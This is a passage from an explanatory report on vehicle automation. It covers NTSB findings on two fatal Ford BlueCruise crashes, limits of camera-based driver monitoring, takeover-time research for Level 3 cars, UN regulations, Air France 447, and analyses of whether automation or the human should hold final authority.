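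The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. The table shows the driver's glances after that, as the car's camera recorded them. The distances assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where the driver looked |
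|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 to 120 m | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 to 107 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 to 53 m | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 to 40 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 to 7 m | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 to 0 m | Road |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of the last five. When the first glance began, there was still just enough room to stop if the driver started braking within a little under two seconds. A car braking at 1 g, typically achievable on a dry road, needs about 57 metres to stop from this speed. By the second glance the Honda was only 53 metres away, so braking could have made the crash less severe but not prevented it.

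To recognise the danger in the first glance, the driver would have had to see the Honda and realise that it was stationary, mainly from how fast it seemed to grow. A car 1.75 metres wide spans 0.83 degrees of the visual field at 120 metres and 0.94 degrees at 107 metres. The driver had 0.4 seconds to notice this change of about a tenth of a degree, on a quiet road where drivers don't expect a stopped car. A longer look would have made the danger much more obvious.

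Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The car's automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries and told police of seeing only "a black thing".

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph (116 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help.

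| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 86 | BlueCruise enters hands-free mode |
| 26 | The car alerts the driver to look at the road |
| 23 | The driver's eyes are on the road |
| 5 to 0 | The camera registers the driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | The sensors detect a moving vehicle ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | The sensors detect no vehicle ahead |
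| 0.4 | The sensors detect a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 to 0 | The system requests a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. When the sensors finally detected the Elantra, the system gave the detection a confidence of 0 out of 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The collision warning came too late to help, if it reached the driver at all. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Both people who had stopped died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

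The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. An image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver facing forward, with one hand holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators concluded it was probably a phone. Phone records showed no call or text at the time, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

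The driver could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds, unless the swerving car blocked the view. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds over the same distance. Alcohol, speed, the phone and perhaps a blocked view may all have contributed, so it is hard to say how much was due to the automation. The San Antonio crash is a better example of the out-of-the-loop problem, since the driver was apparently sober, knew the car and had a clear view. Even there, nobody can know whether the same driver would have watched the road more carefully without BlueCruise.

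### What a camera can tell about attention

Both cars had a driver monitoring system with a camera on the steering column facing the driver. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 centimetres at the lower edge of that zone, which is accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the central screen.

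The system then times how long the driver looks away. After five continuous seconds, it gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car slows down. But looking at the windscreen for only 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds and never receive an alert. In San Antonio, the longest look away in the final five seconds lasted 1.6 seconds, so the system classified the driver as attentive until the impact.

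In Philadelphia, the time limit made no difference because the camera registered the driver as looking at the road. A camera can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze but not which object in that direction the driver is looking at, such as a phone half a metre away or a car 100 metres away.

The NTSB tested this in a stationary Mach-E in November 2024. Investigators adjusted the seat and wheel to match the image from the crash and asked a driver of similar height to hold a phone at the top of the wheel. When the driver looked at the phone, the system classified the gaze as on the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. When the driver looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified the gaze as off the road. From its position, the camera could not capture what was between the wheel and the windscreen. The test shows that a driver could have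 used a phone there without triggering an alert, but not what the driver in Philadelphia was looking at.

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show whether the driver understood the scene and intended to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that judges attention by gaze would have classified these drivers as attentive.

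### Findings and Ford's response

NTSB determined that both drivers failed to respond because they relied too much on the automation and became distracted, and that the driver in Philadelphia was also impaired. It found that the high speed, darkness and stationary vehicle in each crash were probably beyond what Ford's collision avoidance systems could handle. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither driver had done so. It made the same criticism of letting them use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and of letting them set that function to allow 20 mph above the limit.

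The board recommended that Ford's monitoring systems detect repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to restrict speeding. It also asked US regulators to require better monitoring and data recording in all new Level 2 cars, and to issue guidelines for designs that keep drivers engaged.

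One such design is shared steering. The board cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, who found that a system that yields more easily to the driver's steering follows the lane less exactly but keeps the driver more engaged. This is more encouraging than Petermeijer's view that sharing control does little for mental engagement. However, shared steering can only help drivers who have their hands on the wheel.

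Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to CBT News. The board mostly criticizes how Ford designed the system. This is compatible with Ford's first point, because a monitoring system that restarts its count after 0.2 seconds is working as Ford intended.

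Ford also says that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but that condition is hard to meet. A US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of older cars from two other manufacturers found no reduction in crashes from Level 2 systems beyond that from collision avoidance.

Counts of BlueCruise crashes are also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators. By the end of 2025, it had reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems, three of them fatal, to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In its own investigation, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, covering BlueCruise and comparable Ford vehicles. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that NHTSA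 had three investigations of BlueCruise open and would review the board's recommendations.

BlueCruise has become more capable and more widely used. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that the current version stays engaged eight times longer than the first. By Bainbridge's argument, this could make supervision harder, because drivers take part less often. The NTSB cites a field study consistent with this, in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer.

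### What Ford knew about confused drivers

Ford had studied these problems before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reviewed confidential company documents about two of the studies.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise, a competing hands-free system, on a motorway in Michigan. Drivers were supposed to correct the steering if the system let the car leave its lane, but one in four thought Super Cruise would do it. Four-fifths did not notice the first warning to take over, a flashing green light, although they noticed later ones. Some drivers worried they would become complacent.

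In 2019, Ford tested its own system, still in development, on a motorway in California. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. Sixty per cent wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane by itself if it drifted out. When Ford simulated a situation that required the driver to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and warnings, and that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. It also says neither customer feedback nor its research since launch has shown that drivers find the system confusing. General Motors says the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology.

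Drivers who understand the system may still fail to supervise it. The board concluded that the San Antonio driver knew BlueCruise well, having bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. It says unfamiliarity played no part in either crash, though it could not determine how well the Philadelphia driver knew the system. Ford's studies mainly measured whether people knew they had to supervise the car. The San Antonio driver apparently knew this and still looked away, and clearer graphics would probably not have changed that.

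### Rules for monitoring drivers

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. Many other countries apply UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road. If the driver looks away, the system must warn them within five seconds to look back. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate, and eventually the car must stop itself. If a driver repeatedly fails to stay engaged, the system must lock them out for the rest of the journey.

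The amendments agreed in January 2026 allow hands-free driving on motorways. This makes the camera more important, because the car can no longer use the driver's grip as evidence of engagement. But the five-second limit is the same one BlueCruise used in 2024, and on its own it would not have produced another alert in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, sets stricter criteria for its top scores. A car should warn drivers when they look away for three seconds continuously, or when their shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car should also detect a phone in certain positions around the upper part of the steering wheel.

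It is uncertain whether the rule on repeated glances would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB says that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That figure seems to include all the time looking away that led to the first alert, but the alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so most of that time fell outside the 30-second period. Excluding that time leaves a recorded total of 10 to 13 seconds. The driver may also have looked at the road for two seconds between the two alerts, which would have reset the count. The count might then have reached 10 seconds only just before the impact, or not at all. The three-second limit would have helped more reliably, because the alert that came 8 seconds before the crash would have come at least two seconds earlier.

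## Handing control back to the human

A Level 3 driver may read or watch a film, so when the car nears a situation it cannot handle, it has to return control to someone who may not know what is on the road. Whether the handover works depends on two lengths of time. *Takeover time* is how long the driver needs to resume control after the car's request. The *time budget* is how long the driver has between the request and the car reaching its limit.

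Mercedes-Benz chose to give drivers of its Level 3 cars ten seconds to take back control. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that United Nations rules allow for such systems, a car travels about 361 metres in that time.

### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h while the driver types on a tablet. The car detects that the lane markings end 361 metres ahead, at roadworks. The times in this table are invented, and the distances assume the car holds its speed.

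| Time since the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car sounds a tone and asks the driver to take over |
| 0.7 s | 25 m | The driver looks up at the road |
| 1.8 s | 65 m | The driver has put down the tablet and is holding the wheel |
| 2.7 s | 98 m | The driver deliberately steers or brakes for the first time |
| 6 s | 217 m | The driver has finished changing lanes |
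| 6 to 10 s | 217 to 361 m | The driver steadies the car in the new lane |
| 10 s | 361 m | The car would have reached its limit |

The takeover time here is 2.7 seconds and the time budget is 10 seconds, which leaves 7.3 seconds to change lanes and recover from mistakes.

The table has no row for understanding because nobody can observe when it begins or ends. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists the driver's steps as perceiving the request, processing it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet to the controls, and acting. A driver can turn the wheel before working out what is wrong.

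Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure the time until the driver makes a deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The second definition is more useful because the time drivers take to get their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between easy and difficult situations.

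### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among the averages, not among individual drivers.

Much of the range comes from what the experiments asked people to do. The longest average came from a study in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers had to do nothing but brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average.

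In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver is being careful.

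The group also built a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. In the model's baseline case, a Level 3 car makes an audible request for an urgent takeover. The driver is looking away from the road, is not holding a device, and has no other traffic to consider.

| Change from the baseline | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
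| No audible signal | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, and other traffic by 1.20. Together they raise it from 2.15 to about 3.25 seconds.

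A handheld device can delay a takeover because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over more promptly out of caution.

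Practice had a large effect, with drivers responding about a second faster the second time they took over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the published times come from drivers who had practised minutes earlier. By contrast, the owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without being asked to take over.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment, younger drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 60 would need more than seven seconds. Reported averages usually exclude drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set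 a safe time budget.

### Why one time budget does not suit everyone

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often use seven seconds, but one of the first studies to do so found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Another concluded that seven seconds might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

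The recommendations differ partly because the experiments involved different drivers, speeds and traffic. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. The researchers also had different aims. Wan and Wu wanted a safe and efficient takeover, so they tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found ten seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older people how they felt about the takeover, and the participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

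Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that outcomes follow an inverted U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, then slowly get worse once it is longer than necessary. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and the takeover becomes inefficient.

The evidence for the left side of this curve is much stronger than for the right. In eight of the eleven studies that the review tabulates, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those studies could not have found the point at which extra time starts to do harm. Experiments with two-stage warnings, in which drivers get one signal to prepare and a second to act, give some support for the right side. Drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the signals, and with nine they paid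 more attention to their previous activity. According to the review, safety should level off with longer budgets, and the decline is mainly due to efficiency and the driver's experience.

### Adding a buffer to the predicted time

Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from factors such as traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. In the studies reviewed, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

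Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested part of this idea with 57 people in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participant watched a blue box on a screen and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one. When the car was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a crash site, it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. Participants then had to change lanes to get past. Each did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the box task.

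No drivers crashed, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and were less satisfied with their performance. Harder versions of the box task also reduced the safety margin but had no clear effect on braking or steering.

Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds did best, but the researchers did not set the buffers. Every budget was seven seconds, and the buffer was whatever remained after the driver had taken over, so these drivers had taken over within one or two seconds. The extra time may have helped them, but quick drivers, or drivers in easy situations, may do better anyway. The result also does not cover buffers longer than seven seconds. Li and colleagues, who deliberately varied the buffer from three to six seconds, found that drivers preferred four.

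After each takeover, participants in Liang's experiment said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. The researchers used these answers to derive a rule for how long a driver should get, which adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule is awkward around 3 seconds, because a driver predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets 8.40 seconds, almost a second less than the 9.35 given to a driver predicted to take 3.0.

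The rule matched participants' preferred budgets better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. But most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably also have reduced the error. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the driver. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the participants drove with an adaptive budget.

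A car can give the driver a long budget only if it identifies the limit early enough. It may have the location of a motorway exit from the start of the journey, but it has to detect a fallen load with its sensors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles over new kinds of alert.

### What counts as a good takeover

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging a takeover. The 2026 review found 38 different indicators, most of which fall into a few groups.

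| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | How soon the driver acts | The driver may act before understanding the situation |
| Smallest time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | Hard braking can improve the figure |
| Peak braking and steering | How abrupt the response was | Some emergencies require an abrupt response |
| Lane position and steering afterwards | How steadily the driver controls the car | A steady driver may still have missed a hazard |
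| Awareness of the situation | What the driver has noticed and understood | Questions interrupt the drive or rely on memory |
| Driver's own ratings | Stress, comfort and satisfaction | Drivers may misjudge how well they did |

The first two measures can favour the worse driver. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 100 km/h, each with a stopped vehicle 194 metres ahead and another car close behind. The first driver brakes as hard as possible one second after the request. The second spends three seconds looking at the road and the mirrors, then takes two seconds to move into a gap in the next lane.

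| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1 s | 3 s |
| Smallest time to collision with the stopped vehicle | 6 s | 2 s |
| Peak deceleration | 8 m/s² | Almost none |

The first driver took over sooner and stayed further from the stopped vehicle. But that driver also braked hard for an obstacle 167 metres away, and the car behind may not have stopped in time. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under high mental workload or with short time budgets similarly responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

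Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road. They also know that a request to take over is coming. In Liang's experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself, which is too soon for anyone to become bored or fall asleep.

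The 2026 review cites an analysis of 1,143 real-road takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, in which the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. These drivers may have been faster because they were already watching the road, so the difference does not prove that simulators exaggerate takeover times. Simulators are more reliable for showing which conditions slow drivers down than for measuring the delay in seconds.

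### An abrupt handback in the air

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had no time to prepare before taking over. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

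| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 2:10:05 | The speed readings become incorrect and the autopilot disconnects |
| About 2:11:35 | The captain returns, with the aircraft already in a stall |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

This takeover was fast by the usual measure, because one of the two copilots took the controls straight away. But that copilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft, and neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for dealing with it. The crew had nearly four and a half minutes between the disconnection and the impact, but they never worked out what was happening. They did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, or that it had stalled.

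The aircraft also became harder to fly safely just as control returned to a startled human. As the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres, and turbulence made precise control difficult. FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes the BEA's explanation that the excessive inputs came from "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". A lack of training in the delicate handling that high altitude requires made this worse. According to the magazine Flying, the investigators concluded that the crew eventually suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

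More warning might have reduced the shock, but the autopilot had lost the speed data it relied on and could not have kept flying for another ten seconds. The crew mainly needed to know what had failed and what to do. The BEA's 41 recommendations include changes to pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design. Car drivers are likely to find a sudden handback harder, since they have far less training and much less time to avoid a collision.

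### What the car does if nobody takes over

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes this a requirement for systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which later amendments raised to 130 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

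The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*, and the fallback a *minimum risk manoeuvre*.

| Situation | Example | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| An event it knows about in advance | The motorway exit on the driver's route | Issues a transition demand |
| An event it does not know about in advance | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | Issues a transition demand |
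| The driver does not take over | The driver is asleep | Performs a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| A severe failure | The brakes fail | Performs a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| An imminent collision | A vehicle ahead that moderate braking cannot avoid | Performs an emergency manoeuvre |

The car must keep driving after it issues the demand, and it must manage whatever happens while the system is active, including failures. It switches off any built-in display that the driver is using for something else. It must also operate the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see the road. The driver can override the system at any time, and the car stores data that can later establish how the driver and the system interacted. (Who is legally liable during the transition is a separate matter.)

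These rules prevent the deficit of control described earlier, in which the machine has given up control and the human has not yet taken over. They also reduce the need for long-range sensors. The regulation treats a collision as imminent if the car could avoid it only by braking at 5 m/s² or more. From 130 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs 130 metres to stop. If it held its speed for ten seconds before braking, it would have to detect a stationary obstacle about 490 metres away. Because the car must handle sudden obstacles itself, the driver's ten seconds can be reserved for situations that develop more slowly.

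A minimum risk manoeuvre still carries risk. The regulation lists places where the car might stop, including the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the lane it is already in. Some systems can change lanes to reach a safer place. But a car that stops in its own lane at night becomes the same kind of obstacle as the Honda in San Antonio, and the drivers behind may be relying on automation that cannot detect it.

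### Whether Level 3 makes sense

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that SAE's definition of Level 3 was incomplete because it left the fallback to the driver. Under the 2016 version, the car asks the driver to take over and then disengages after an appropriate time, so nobody is driving if the driver does not respond.

They compare this with other designs by calculating the expected value of each. Let *P* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *B*ₕ the benefit when the human does so successfully, *B*ₘ the benefit when the machine makes a safe stop instead, and *C* the cost of nobody being in control. If the car disengages regardless of what the driver does, the expected value is

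*P*·*B*ₕ − (1 − *P*)·*C*

If it keeps control until the driver has taken over, and otherwise makes a safe stop, the expected value is

*P*·*B*ₕ + (1 − *P*)·*B*ₘ

The second is larger by (1 − *P*)(*B*ₘ + *C*). A third design lets the driver refuse the request, in which case the car makes a safe stop, but the system still disengages if the driver doesn't answer.

For example, suppose *B*ₕ is 10, *B*ₘ is 6 and *C* is 100. In 90% of cases the driver takes over. In 4% the driver would refuse if given the option, and in 6% the driver does not respond.

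| Design | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Car disengages after a fixed time | −1.0 |
| Car disengages after a fixed time unless the driver refuses | 3.2 |
| Car keeps control until the driver has taken over | 9.6 |

A fourth design, in which the car disengages almost immediately, is the worst, because fewer drivers can respond in time and those who do drive worse. Something close to this happened on flight 447.

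The calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often under the first and third designs, but they might respond less often if they knew the car would stop by itself. In this example, the conclusion would hold even if no driver ever responded, because a safe stop every time is worth 6 and disengaging is worth −1. More seriously, the car may be requesting help because something has failed, and the same failure could prevent it from stopping safely. A poor attempt at stopping is still better than no control at all, but a car that stops poorly might not be safe enough to put on the road.

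Inagaki and Sheridan also consider having the car brake gently when it makes the request, which gives the driver more time. If a car slowed steadily from 130 to 80 km/h over the first five seconds of a ten-second budget, it would take about 14.7 seconds to cover the same 361 metres. Braking may also alert the driver and reduce panic. However, if the car would handle the emergency better than the driver, encouraging the driver to take over could make the outcome worse.

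Inagaki and Sheridan propose either adding a level between 3 and 4 or redefining Level 3 so that the car performs the fallback when the driver does not respond. One objection is that a car that can always reach a safe state without human help already meets the definition of Level 4. They reply that, unlike in a Level 4 car, the driver is still expected to respond to a request, and the car stops only if the driver does not.

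This difference is also the best argument for keeping Level 3. The label is a way to tell drivers that they may look away but must stay awake and ready. The category covers cars that can usually stop safely but cannot guarantee it after every failure. A higher level would not necessarily mean a more useful car, since one that pulled over every kilometre and waited for its driver to get it moving again could still qualify as Level 4.

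Regulation 157 requires the fallback that Inagaki and Sheridan wanted. Their criticism therefore applies more to the SAE definition, and to any car built only to satisfy it, than to the Level 3 cars sold in Europe.

### Carmakers withdraw their Level 3 systems

Those cars have sold poorly. BMW (2023) announced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in Germany, saying it would let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h, even in the dark. The system went on sale in 2024. The revised 7 Series, which BMW (2026) presented on 22 April 2026, no longer offers it. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, a BMW spokesperson told the trade paper Automobilwoche about the withdrawal.

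Mercedes had already made a similar decision about Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both companies consider the technology too expensive for the few situations in which drivers can use it. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme, AutoDrive, in 2025.

According to BMWBlog, BMW's system did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. S&P Global says these systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and that drivers can use them only in the few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, that have incorporated Regulation 157 into their own law. In March 2026, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low for Level 3 to be profitable but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged.

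None of these companies has said that it withdrew because drivers failed to take over. The withdrawals are evidence about cost, demand and law, but they don't show whether Level 3 handoffs are safe. Few people bought the systems, and they used them at low speeds, so their experience could provide little evidence about takeovers at 130 km/h.

S&P Global expects Level 3 to become more viable as sensors get cheaper and computers more powerful, but to grow more slowly than advanced Level 2 until at least 2030. BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the old system's limit. However, the driver may have to intervene without a request from the car.

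## When the machine takes control from the human

A Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over and stops by itself only if nobody does. Other systems take control without the operator's permission. An emergency braking system brakes for a driver who has not noticed that the traffic has stopped, and some fighter aircraft pull themselves out of a dive. Such systems conflict with a principle many engineers accept, that the human should always have final authority.

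### The final-authority principle

According to *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), the aviation researchers David Woods and Charles Billings held that the human must remain "the final authority over the automation". Automation may advise, warn and carry out instructions, but a person must be able to refuse or reverse what it does.

Designers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a system's life, so someone has to be there to deal with what they missed. People also usually hold the operator responsible for safety, and by the rule of consistency an operator should not be responsible for more than they have authority over. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic also places control with the human, requiring drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

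Inagaki objects that final authority is useful only if the person can exercise it in time. An airliner's collision avoidance system gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other, and a terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before the predicted impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before a crash. Airline pilots also have far more training than drivers, so the case for letting the machine act alone is stronger in cars.

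People can also misuse their authority to override an automatic system when they have time to act. In July 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over southern Germany. Their collision avoidance systems coordinated to instruct one crew to descend and the other to climb. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Each crew had the authority to disregard its instruction, but the instructions were safe only if both crews followed them.

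Inagaki proposes that final authority should pass between human and machine according to the situation. For example, if an engine fails during take-off, the aircraft should brake if it is below a certain speed, called V1, and take off if it is above it. In Inagaki's analysis, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. If it is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed, the computer should decide. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

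He adds that a machine may act without instructions in an emergency if the operator approved such actions beforehand. This partly preserves the principle, because the human still decides, but earlier and with more time to think. A driver who buys a car with emergency braking has given weaker approval, and may not know when the car will brake.

### A driver who fails to brake

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to compare warning a driver with acting for the driver. In their first case, the car in front brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. If the computer detects danger, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

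Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and *h* the probability that the driver heeds a warning in time. The chance of preventing the accident is then

with automatic braking: *d* × *n*

with a warning: *d* × *n* × *h*

Inagaki and Sheridan give no values. If, for example, *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.8, automatic braking prevents about 94% of the accidents and a warning about 75%. Since *h* cannot be more than 1, a warning cannot do better than braking on this measure.

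The computer may also detect a danger that does not exist. If this happens in one safe episode in 1,000, then 100,000 safe episodes in which the driver is not braking will produce 0.001 × 0.99 × 100,000 = 99 needless interventions with either design. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to ignore the next one, whereas needless braking may cause a rear-end collision.

Which design is better overall therefore depends on how rare real danger is. Suppose the driver fails to react to a real danger in one episode for every 100,000 safe ones. Braking then prevents 0.19 more accidents than warning, but it also replaces 99 needless warnings with needless brakings. Braking is the better choice if fewer than about one in 530 needless brakings causes an equally serious accident. If real danger were ten times rarer, the limit would be one in 5,300.

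A designer can reduce false alarms by having the computer wait for more data, but waiting makes a warning less effective because the driver has less time to respond. Automatic brakes respond faster than a driver, so a braking system can wait longer and could have a lower false-alarm rate than a warning system.

The formulas assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, but with these numbers the assumption hardly matters. The chance that both checks succeed is 95% if their failures coincide as often as possible and 94% if they never coincide. Needless interventions could rise only from 99 to 100.

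Independence matters much more where a needless intervention requires two errors. Suppose a system intervenes needlessly only if it misjudges both the driver and the traffic, and each error has a probability of 0.01. The errors would coincide once in 10,000 episodes if they were independent, but once in 100 if a single fault, such as a failing processor, caused both.

Measuring *h* on alert drivers would overstate how well warnings work, because drivers who have failed to brake are more likely than others to be asleep or ill.

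### A driver who steers into danger

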